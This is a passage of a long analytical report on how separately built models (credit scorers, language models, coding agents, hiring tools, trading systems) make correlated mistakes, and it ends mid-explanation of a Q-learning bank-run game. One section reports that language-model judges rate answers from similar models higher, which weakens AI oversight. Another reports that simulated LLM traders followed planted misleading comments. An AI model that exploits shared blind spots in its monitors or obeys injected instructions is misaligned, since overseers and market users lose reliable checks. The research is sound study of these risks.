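Some lenders almost certainly stopped lending because they lost funding, and others probably stopped because of doubts about their models. Most were private companies that published little about their finances, so it is hard to tell how many stopped for each reason. The best evidence would be how much cash and unused credit each lender had on the day it stopped.

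Neither explanation requires the lenders' models to have made the same mistakes. If funding was the cause, lenders would have cut back lending whatever their models predicted. If distrust was the cause, the lenders all lacked data from a pandemic, but they stopped lending before most of the resulting errors could lead to bad loans. The cutback hurt businesses that could not borrow.

### How relief breaks the link to default

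Relief measures in 2020 changed what a missed payment meant. A borrower whose bank let her skip three payments was not late, even if she had lost her job.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers lose much of their income. Before the pandemic, 20% of people in that position defaulted, compared with 2% of everyone else, so a model using those rates predicts 56 defaults. If payment holidays prevent three quarters of the defaults among the 200, only 26 borrowers default, less than half the number predicted. This is one reason a bank might put an overlay on its loss model, as many did in 2020.

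Refitting the model can then cause the opposite error. In the new records, only 5% of people who lose much of their income default, so the refitted model will predict too few defaults once the payment holidays end. Every lender in the country has records from the same relief period, so their refitted models may all make this mistake.

The Brazilian credit records described earlier may show the start of this process. Each month, Maia Polo and colleagues drew 20,000 people at random from a database of one million. The label marked whether a person fell 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months, and the five features included how punctually the person had paid credit card bills. To measure the shift between two periods, the researchers trained a classifier to tell which period a record came from. The more easily it can do so, the more the data have changed. They ran it once with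 the features alone and once with the features and the label, which gives the two totals in this equation:

total shift = shift in the features + shift in the link between the features and late payment

The change in the link is the gap between the two totals, and this gap widened from February 2020.

However, this measure cannot show whether late payments became more or less common. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the ratio of each record's probability in the later period to its probability in the earlier one, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the later records. If 10% of a group used to pay late, a fall to 5% and a rise to 16% both give a divergence of about 0.017. The Brazilian results are therefore consistent with both the relief that Maia Polo and colleagues suspected and a rise in missed payments.

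In the US, relief also affected the inputs that models use. The stimulus law let borrowers defer payments without being reported as late to the credit bureaus. Renton (2020), in *Lenders Are Having Trouble Figuring Out Who is Creditworthy Today*, called this a blind spot and reported that it had led banks and other lenders to tighten their criteria considerably. New personal loans fell from 226,000 in the week ending March 22 to 79,000 in the week ending May 10, although fewer people may also have wanted to borrow. If Renton is right, lenders reacted in the same way to missing information, whatever their models predicted.

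Some of the fear in spring 2020 turned out to be excessive. The Kabbage note that had sold for about 6 in early April traded at 90 in mid-July. The April price may partly reflect a shortage of buyers, but by the summer investors no longer seemed to expect very high losses.

### How the loans turned out

Loans that lenders did make provide more direct evidence on whether the models were wrong. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) studies millions of US car loans from 23 lenders. Some lenders decide applications automatically on one side of a cut-off and send the rest to a person. Borrowers just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar, so a difference in their defaults shows the effect of human review.

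After the pandemic began, the automatically approved loans performed significantly worse than the loans a person had reviewed. The gap was largest among high-risk borrowers. Lenders that relied entirely on automation also had higher default risk than those that combined it with human review. Khoei attributes this to models trained on pre-pandemic data.

This result is consistent with relief making models predict too many defaults, because a model can overestimate the total number of defaults and still approve the wrong people. But the comparison does not show whether different lenders' models approved the same bad risks, so it cannot establish that their errors were correlated.

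In China, by contrast, fintech lenders expanded personal lending by more than banks did during the pandemic, according to a study by Bao and Huang that Ben-David and colleagues cite. The fintech loans then performed poorly, though in earlier years they had performed about as well as bank loans. Automated lenders therefore do not always stop lending when conditions change. The Chinese lenders may have had enough funding to keep trusting their models for too long, but they may also have lowered their standards or attracted weaker borrowers.

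However, Leonardo Gambacorta and co-authors found that a Chinese fintech lender's machine learning model held up better after a credit shock than traditional models did. This suggests that more complex models do not always fail first. But the study compared models at a single lender, so it does not show that lenders with such models would avoid failing together.

Shoeibi and colleagues also checked whether refitting would have helped with the LendingClub loans described earlier. Models trained on loans from 2016 ranked that year's borrowers only slightly better than the models from 2013 did. The researchers then changed some labels to test their detection method. It detected only the larger changes, so it could have missed a subtle change in the link between features and default.

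### Upstart's model in 2025

Upstart is a US company whose model assesses borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Upstart's staff do no work on more than 90% of the loans. The model's assessments became unusually cautious in the third quarter of 2025, while other lenders were doing well.

Upstart's conversion rate, the number of loans divided by the number of genuine requests for an offer, fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third (Upstart, 2025). A change in how the company counts requests for home loans accounted for less than half a percentage point of the drop. At the second-quarter rate, Upstart would have made about 69,000 more loans than the 428,056 it made in the third quarter.

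Applications rose by over 30% and the number of loans by 15%. But total lending of $2.9 billion was below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and the share price fell by almost 15%.

In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), managers attribute the fall mainly to the model's response to economic data. The company's index of economic risk to borrowers had risen by almost 0.2 points over the summer before falling back. Customers were also repaying loans early more often, which reduces the interest a lender earns, so the model raised rates to compensate. It refused more of the weaker applicants and offered stronger ones slightly higher rates.

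Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said part of the response came from sampling error. If a lender follows 10,000 borrowers in one occupation, and 2% miss a payment in a normal month, the share will exceed 2.14% by chance alone in about one month in six. A model that reacts to each month's data will therefore sometimes tighten lending when nothing has changed. Averaging four months of data would halve the error, but the lender would take longer to notice a real recession. Gu said new methods should halve the unwanted monthly swings in the conversion rate caused by recalibrating the model.

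Dave Girouard, the chief executive, called the episode a "speed bump". He argued that it is better for a model to overreact than to underreact, and said the company does not overrule its model. The chief financial officer expected some of the effect to last into the fourth quarter.

Other lenders did not pull back in the same way. An analyst on the call pointed out that lending had been strong at Upstart's competitors LendingClub and SoFi. John Hecht, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, found Upstart's explanation confusing and "in contrast to the overall market", according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025).

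If the model did overreact, it failed alone. An applicant it refused could try a competitor, which was much harder to do in March 2020. Much of the cost fell on Upstart's shareholders. But more than 100 banks and credit unions use the same model, so all the loans they make through Upstart were exposed to the same tightening.

The model may not have been wrong. Gu accepted that, in hindsight, the response could be called something of a false alarm, but Girouard would not go that far. The applicants whom the model refused have no Upstart loans to default on, so researchers would have to check the refusals against how these people handled loans from other lenders.

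Upstart's case shows that one lender's model can tighten credit while its competitors keep lending, but a single case can't show how often this happens. As a listed company, Upstart has to explain disappointing results to investors, who would rather hear about a brief overreaction than a lasting fault. A private lender can make the same mistake without anyone outside finding out. Researchers are also more likely to study a month when dozens of lenders stop lending than one when their models make unrelated mistakes. To estimate how often models fail together, researchers need to test many models on the same cases, including uneventful ones.

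## Measurements of shared mistakes among machine learning models

Machine learning researchers can give hundreds of models the same questions and compare their mistakes one by one, which economists can rarely do with lenders' models. They have found that separately built models share more mistakes than they would by chance. But most of their studies test models under one set of conditions, and the overlap could grow or shrink when conditions change.

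### How to measure shared mistakes

Suppose two lenders' models each predict which of 1,000 borrowers will default. Model A is wrong about 100 borrowers and model B about 200.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Model A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the mistakes were unrelated, both models would be wrong on 10% × 20% = 2% of borrowers, or 20 people. Both are wrong on 60 borrowers, three times as many. A regulator worried about joint losses would care most about the number of shared mistakes. One drawback of using the ratio to measure similarity is that its maximum depends on the error rates. Here the maximum is five, because the models can't share more than model A's 100 mistakes. If both models were wrong half the time, the maximum would be two.

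The share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong is less useful. It is 82% here, but two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would also reach 82%, mostly by both being right. Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects for this. By chance, models A and B would both be right or both be wrong in (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 74% of cases. Error consistency is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

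(0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31

A value of 0 means the two models' mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means both models are wrong about exactly the same cases. The ordinary correlation between their mistakes is similar, at 0.33.

A loan either defaults or doesn't, so two models that are both wrong about a borrower have made the same mistake, but on a multiple-choice question they can choose different wrong answers. One way to measure shared mistakes is to take only the questions that both models got wrong and calculate how often they chose the same answer. This ignores how often both are wrong, so two models that were both wrong on only one question in 1,000 would score 100% if they chose the same answer to it.

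Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the models were right independently of each other and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other options. Suppose that two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and always put all their probability on one option. Each is right on 70 questions. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15, including 9 where they choose the same wrong answer. Their observed agreement is 64%, and their chance agreement is (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 52%, so CAPA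 is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. Error consistency would be 0.29, because it counts all 15 joint mistakes as agreement.

### Large language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of language models' mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University's Helm project and the other by the company Hugging Face, and counted how often each pair of models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

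| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if models chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement observed | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs that agreed more than the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |
| Extra agreement if both models come from the same company | 2 points | 7 points |
| Extra agreement if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 14 points | 5 points |

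In the Hugging Face data, which include technical details of each model, sharing a base architecture added another 8 points. Models from different companies could also be nearly identical. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues accept that accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right. Errors in the answer key could also raise agreement, because two good models that both find the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake. Some of the link between accuracy and agreement may therefore come from the questions and their answer key.

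Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks they used. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to avoid it. Goel and colleagues did not establish the cause, and their models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since.

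Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another, because a model marks a mistake as correct when it makes the same one. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A lender that used a second model to review its first model's decisions could have the same problem.

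### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is closer to lending than answering exam questions is, because the forecaster gives a probability and later events show who was right. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

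The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters face the same outcome, like two banks that lend to the same borrower, so their errors move together even if their forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose that half of all questions resolve as "yes", and two people make independent random forecasts that scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.04 for the forecasts, so the correlation between the two people's errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. That is higher than the models' figure, though these forecasters share no information. Correlating the forecasts separately for questions that resolved as "yes" and as "no" would avoid the problem. The résumé ratings that Kim and colleagues also studied have a milder version of this problem, because they measured every model's error against the same human rating.

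Spiro's better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models' forecasts were too high on average, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. Averaging the three would still give forecasts that were 11 points too high. The Metaculus community was much more accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. But the models were given only the question and some background, while people on Metaculus could follow the news.

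Some of the models may have learned the outcomes during training. When Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely, the correlation hardly changed. He also looked for signs that the models had influenced the community's forecasts after ChatGPT's release. He found no significant effect, but with 179 questions he could easily have missed a small one.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

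Eckhardt and Lee had to assume how often different versions of a program fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured how often this happens. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a version of the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran every version on a million random inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

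Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models and asked for the program in three languages. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed a screening test of 200 inputs. They then tested those 48 programs on a million more inputs.

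| Programs | Number of programs | Inputs on which two or more would fail if independent | Inputs on which two or more failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

The number 419 appears in all three languages almost certainly because the programs share a mistake. Part of the task is to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5.

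Using different coding systems reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that programs fail together because some inputs are hard for nearly everyone.

Ron and colleagues still consider it worthwhile to combine programs. They tested every possible panel of three, with each panel deciding by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a panel. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 failed 173 times on average. About 68% of panels never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The panels that did fail had about 416 failures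 each, and none had more than 419. Voting therefore removed most of the separate mistakes but kept the shared one, much as the variance formula would suggest.

A single specification with one tricky piece of geometry may be unusual. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 coding problems, twelve language models and five programming languages. They left out problems too easy or too hard to reveal differences between programs, and excluded programs that failed three basic tests.

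Single programs solved 88% of problems on average, and majority votes among five programs solved 91%. This gain was 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model, 37% when they used the same programming language, and 42% when they shared a style of instruction. No mixture of models did better than the best model alone.

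Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, which are the closest these experiments come to unfamiliar conditions. Their score, which is the number of standard deviations by which joint failures exceed the expected number, rose from 2.0 on ordinary tests to 3.4 on edge cases. However, for a given correlation, this score grows with roughly the square root of the number of tests. There were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, which alone would have raised the score to about 3.0. The increase is therefore weak evidence that unusual inputs make programs fail together more often.

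Unlike the results on multiple-choice questions, those of Nogueira and colleagues showed that stronger models' failures were less correlated with other models' failures, perhaps because stronger models avoided the simple mistakes that weaker models share. The studies also used different measures. Kim and colleagues tested whether two models choose the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues tested whether two programs fail the same tests. It is therefore too early to say that models generally make more similar mistakes as they improve.

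Human programmers may be another source of variety. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared programs from 14 models with programs that people had submitted to an online contest site before such models were common. They counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed. Pairing programs could improve reliability, especially when they came from different sources, but the gain depended on the language and on how the researchers generated the programs.

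### What happens to accuracy after a shift

A model's accuracy on data like its training data often predicts its accuracy on different data very closely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on both kinds of data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

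In one test, researchers trained models to classify satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, then tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. A line relating accuracy on the earlier images to accuracy on the later ones explained 98% of the variation among 162 models. On a standard set of small photographs, methods as simple as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar known image, followed the same line as large neural networks. Changing the type of model, the length of training or the amount of similar data shifted a model's accuracy before and after the change in images, but the two accuracies stayed on the same line.

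This suggests that a shift lowers the accuracy of different types of model in a similar way, though not necessarily on the same cases. In 2022, Christina Baek and colleagues reported that agreement between neural networks often follows a line too, close to the line for accuracy.

Suppose that two loan models each have 90% accuracy and agree on 90% of borrowers. Each model is then wrong on 5% of borrowers where the other is right, and both are wrong on another 5%. After a shift, accuracy and agreement both fall to 80%. Each model is now wrong on 10% of borrowers where the other is right, and both are wrong on another 10%. Joint mistakes have doubled, but the correlation between the models' mistakes has fallen slightly, from 0.44 to 0.38. A regulator who tracked only the correlation would conclude that the models had become safer as a group, while one who tracked only joint mistakes might think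 they had become more alike.

Models' accuracy on familiar data does not always predict their accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues also tested models that look for tumours in images of tissue. Many models had about 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, but on images from a new hospital the same models ranged from about 50%, no better than tossing a coin, to 95%. The relationship also failed for photographs with some kinds of artificial noise. In such cases, a hospital's choice of model matters a great deal, but the hospital can't base that choice on accuracy on familiar data.

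The choice of training data can also matter. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models first trained on a large, general collection of images followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife photographs. The satellite models showed no such difference. Extra data may therefore protect a model from some shifts but not others, and a lender would not know in advance which kind it would face.

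Models trained on tables of data, the kind lenders mostly use, show a similar pattern. Across all the tasks and methods that Gardner and colleagues tested, accuracy before the shift had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy after it. A well-tuned standard model lost between about 1 percentage point of accuracy, when predicting income in another region, and 34 points, when predicting whether pupils at another school would answer a question correctly. Some methods designed to cope with a shift reduced the loss, but they were less accurate on familiar data. No method consistently beat the standard ones.

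The home equity loans described earlier had the second-largest loss of accuracy. But that test compared borrowers in different risk bands, whereas in a recession borrowers in the same band become riskier. Gardner and colleagues also found that methods designed to cope with a change in the outcome rate did not remove the resulting loss of accuracy. If defaults become more common, models that learned the old rate will tend to predict too few. Different lenders' models would then err in the same direction, as did the three types of model that Shoeibi and colleagues tested on later LendingClub loans.

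None of these studies measures how much the mistakes of credit models in actual use overlap before and after a shift. To measure this, researchers would need to apply several lenders' models, unchanged, to the same borrowers before and during a downturn and tabulate the models' joint mistakes in each period. Gardner and colleagues have published their data and code, so researchers could already run a version of this test on the home equity loans, though with models built for research.

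### One vendor's hiring recommendations

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) audited hiring models in actual use, covering 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players. Pymetrics recommends against about 42% of applications, and the employer then usually rejects them.

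Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if every recommendation were independent. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% got none, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten jobs, so that 4% is about 20 people. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each job's rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found that more people were rejected for all their jobs than chance predicts.

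The vendor's process explains some of this. Twelve of its games are the same for every job, and it reuses a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against an applicant for most of a year. Different employers also shared 42 of the models. But when the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them.

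Real differences between applicants could also explain some of the rejections. Suppose employers decide independently, but half of applicants have a 20% chance of rejection by each and the other half a 64% chance. The average rejection rate is still 42%, but 8.5% of people who apply for four jobs would be rejected from all four. Among people who apply for ten, only 0.6% would be rejected from all of them, so this example would not account for the 4%.

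For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to the number expected if the companies had decided independently. But the economists designed the applicants to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that could lead real employers to reject the same people. The contrast is consistent with an effect of the shared vendor, but it can't separate that effect from the effect of applicants' quality.

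Using different vendors might not stop firms from rejecting the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a different language model to rank 60 real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen at random. Some of those rejected by every firm may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms hired the best applicants most often when they used the latest models and least often when they all used the same model. The latest models were more alike than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

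The pymetrics audit is strong evidence that applicants get similar results from one vendor's models, but it does not show that those models fail together. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell which rejections were mistakes. Their data include the start of the pandemic, but they did not compare results before and after it. That comparison could have shown whether rejections became more alike, but not whether more of them were wrong, which would require evidence of how the rejected applicants performed elsewhere.

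## Automated trading: August 2007 and simulated markets

Each trade in a market moves the price that every other trader faces, whereas one employer's rejection of an applicant does not change the applicant that the next employer's model evaluates. One firm's sale can therefore cause losses at firms whose models have made no mistake. This seems to have happened in August 2007 to a group of hedge funds that traded by computer model. Researchers have since built artificial markets to study how AI traders affect one another.

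### Three days of losses and a rebound

Most of the hardest-hit funds were "market-neutral", meaning that they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others. To sell shares short, a fund borrows them, sells them and plans to buy them back at a lower price. If all shares fall by 5%, a fund that owns $100 million of shares and is short another $100 million loses $5 million on the shares it owns and gains $5 million on the shares it sold short. Its profit depends only on the difference between the two groups' returns.

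On Tuesday, August 7, 2007, many of these funds began to lose money at a rate that looked almost impossible given their own statistics. The losses continued on Wednesday, although the main stock indexes rose on both days and other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses. On Thursday the US market fell by 3% and the funds lost more money. On Friday much of the loss reversed. The following week, newspapers reported that some funds with long records of steady profit had lost 5% to 30% so far that month.

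Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, calculated what a simple, well-known strategy would have earned that week. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to the difference. It makes money when prices bounce back and loses money when they keep moving in the same direction, as they do while someone is selling off a large portfolio. Its losses can therefore reveal a large forced sale even if no fund followed exactly this rule.

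| August 2007 | Return without extra borrowing | Return with 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week, including Monday | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's daily volatility in 2006. Leverage of 8:1 means that a fund's long and short positions together are worth eight times its own capital. Khandani and Lo chose this level because a fund needed nearly 8:1 leverage in 2006 to earn what it could have earned with 2:1 in 1998. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money went into the same opportunities.

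A fund that kept all its positions would have had an unremarkable week. Halving them on Wednesday evening, as a cautious manager or nervous lender might have required, would have increased its loss between Tuesday and Friday from about 4% to about 10%.

### Signs of a forced sale

The rebound is the best evidence that someone had to sell in a hurry. If the shares had fallen because of bad news about the companies, they would probably have stayed down. The strategy also lost the most on several groups of mid-sized companies, up to 9.3% in three days. Such funds would find these shares most attractive, because small companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk and shares in the largest companies offer little profit.

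The timing suggests a link to the mortgage market. Firms usually take several business days after the end of a month to value their holdings, so some may have had to face their July losses on subprime mortgages in early August. Khandani and Lo suggest that a firm with both mortgage investments and shares sold the shares because it could sell them quickly. They could not rule out that several managers instead decided to reduce risk, unaware of how many others held the same positions. They had no access to the funds' records and called their conclusions tentative.

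The same strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default led to huge losses at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that traded mainly bonds. By 2007, more firms ran both credit and share-trading strategies, and the share strategies held more money and probably used more leverage. A shock in one market could therefore spread more easily to the other.

In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to date the sales more precisely. They found signs of a brief sell-off on August 1, between 10:45 and 11:30 in the morning, and a longer one on Monday, August 6, from the opening until 1 p.m. Market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell at quoted prices, also seem to have temporarily withdrawn money starting on August 8. Their simulated portfolios, built on five common ways of valuing shares, suggest that funds were already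 selling in July and continued until the end of the year. The selling was probably not a single event, but the later evidence supports the basic explanation.

### How similar positions spread the loss

The funds had built their models separately but from the same price history, so they found the same patterns. For example, cheap shares had tended to beat expensive ones, and shares that had risen for six months had tended to keep rising. Many funds also used risk software from the same few vendors. As a result, their portfolios overlapped.

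A hypothetical fund has $100 million of capital, owns $400 million of shares and has sold short another $400 million. Mortgage losses force a rival with the same positions to close them. The rival sells the shares both funds own, which fall by 2%, and buys back the shares both are short, which rise by 2%. The first fund loses $8 million on each side, so its capital drops to $84 million. If its lenders cap leverage at 8:1, it can now hold positions worth only $672 million and has to close $128 million of them. Those trades push prices further in the same directions and hurt the next fund.

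The outcome in this example is the same whether or not the fund's forecasts were right. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a deliberately silly strategy, in which funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If enough money is invested this way and one large fund closes its positions quickly, all the other funds lose money.

The events of August 2007 were therefore mainly a joint reaction, probably set off by a retreat that had nothing to do with the funds' share-picking models. But the funds seem to have shared a mistake. They estimated risk from past prices, which included no mass sale of this strategy, so they underestimated how much prices would move if everyone sold at once. Daníelsson and colleagues had warned of this problem in banks' risk models six years earlier.

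### Seven language models and 64 scenarios

Since funds do not reveal their models, nobody could compare how they would have responded to the same news. Researchers can make that comparison with language models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in four respects: the gap between a share's true value and its price, the recent trend, how much the price had been moving, and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's answers over five attempts and split its trade into two parts:

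trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The first part pushes the price towards the true value, and λ measures how strongly a model responds to the gap between the two. If λ is 1.2 and a share worth $120 costs $100, the model would typically buy 24 shares. If it buys 30 in one scenario, the remainder is 6. When another model also buys more than its formula predicts in that scenario, the two remainders move together.

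Ross and colleagues found that remainders were more correlated between more capable models. A pair's average capability significantly predicted this correlation, whether they measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. These regressions explained 58% and 48% of the variation between pairs. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, which casts doubt on mixing providers as a remedy.

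A single model's remainder had an average variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were averaged. By the variance formula for averages, this implies that the typical correlation between two models' remainders was a little under 0.5.

The link to capability is less certain than the significance tests imply. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model is in six of them, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. The two measures of capability can also rank the same model very differently. Among the eight models whose scores the paper lists, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano ranks second from the bottom on MMLU-Pro but third from the top in Chatbot Arena.

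A remainder isn't necessarily a mistake. Two good models may both react sensibly to a price trend or an analyst's opinion, and the calculation counts this as correlation too. Weaker models may also look less alike just because their answers are more random. As with banks' risk models, a higher correlation adds no danger if the models' separate variance has shrunk and their shared variance has not grown. Ross and colleagues recognize that both correlation and variance matter, but they do not report how the shared variance changes with capability.

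### A market with true and false information

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one stock over 100 rounds to see how similar behaviour affects prices. The stock's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. The traders were copies of one language model, mixed with "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. After each round, the price rose if traders had bought more than they sold and fell if they had sold more. Each copy of the model received the current and recent prices, its own cash and share holdings, and a slightly noisy estimate of the true value.

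For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value when there were more language models in the market. In markets without noise traders, the average gap between price and true value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that responded more strongly to it (λ was 1.51, 1.25 and 1.15, respectively). Sonnet, the most capable of the three by both measures, traded most cautiously and left the largest gap.

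So the two jumps alone did not harm pricing. The traders had an easier task than a lender in a recession, however, because their estimate of the value changed as soon as the value did. A lender may have to wait a year or more before it can tell from defaults how far risk has risen.

In a second experiment, every trader received eight comments on the market in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. The language models still priced the share better than noise traders did. In the other version, all eight comments said the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. The average gap between price and value then grew with the number of language models. With no noise traders left, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone.

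After the jump to $120, a trader who believes the estimate is 25% too high puts the value at $96. If the price is still $100, that trader sells when they should buy. With the generic comments, every trade by the language models pushed the price towards its true value. With the misleading comments, only 68% of Gemini's trades did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

The harm came from shared wrong information, which led traders whose agreement was otherwise useful to make the same error. But the experiment made this result likely. The comments contradicted the estimate and included instructions on how to respond, so the test partly measures how readily language models follow instructions. Noise traders ignore comments, which makes them an easy group to beat here. Human traders, or simple programs programmed to discount the estimate, might have done just as badly.

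Ross and colleagues ran each version of the first experiment only five times and each version of the second only three. Every market contained a single model, so the results do not show whether a mixture of models would have done better. The experiments also covered only three models, which makes them weak evidence that more capable models are riskier. Sonnet traded in the wrong direction most often, but the misleading comments raised volatility less in its market than in the other two. Volatility also rose with the number of language-model traders even when the comments were generic, which suggests that prices can be more accurate on average and still swing more widely.

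### Trial-and-error learners in a run on a fund

Language models are not the only kind of AI that trades. Many trading programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that paid off. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, compared both kinds in a game about a mutual fund. There are 50 investors, of whom 30 decide at the same moment whether to redeem their share for $1 or stay until the fund's investments mature. To pay out $1, the fund has to sell assets worth $1.25, so each redemption hurts those who stay. If W investors redeem, one who stays receives on average:

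payoff from staying = (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, between 0 and 1. At a θ of 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody redeems, $1.00 if 20 investors do and $0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should therefore stay if the others stay and redeem if they redeem. Below a θ of 0.5 everyone should redeem whatever the others do, and above about 0.76 everyone should stay. Between those values, a full run and no run are both stable.

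The trial-and-error programs used Q-learning. Each one stores an estimated value for redeeming and another for staying at each level of θ, and usually picks the action with the higher value. After each round, it updates the value of the action it took:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × latest payoff

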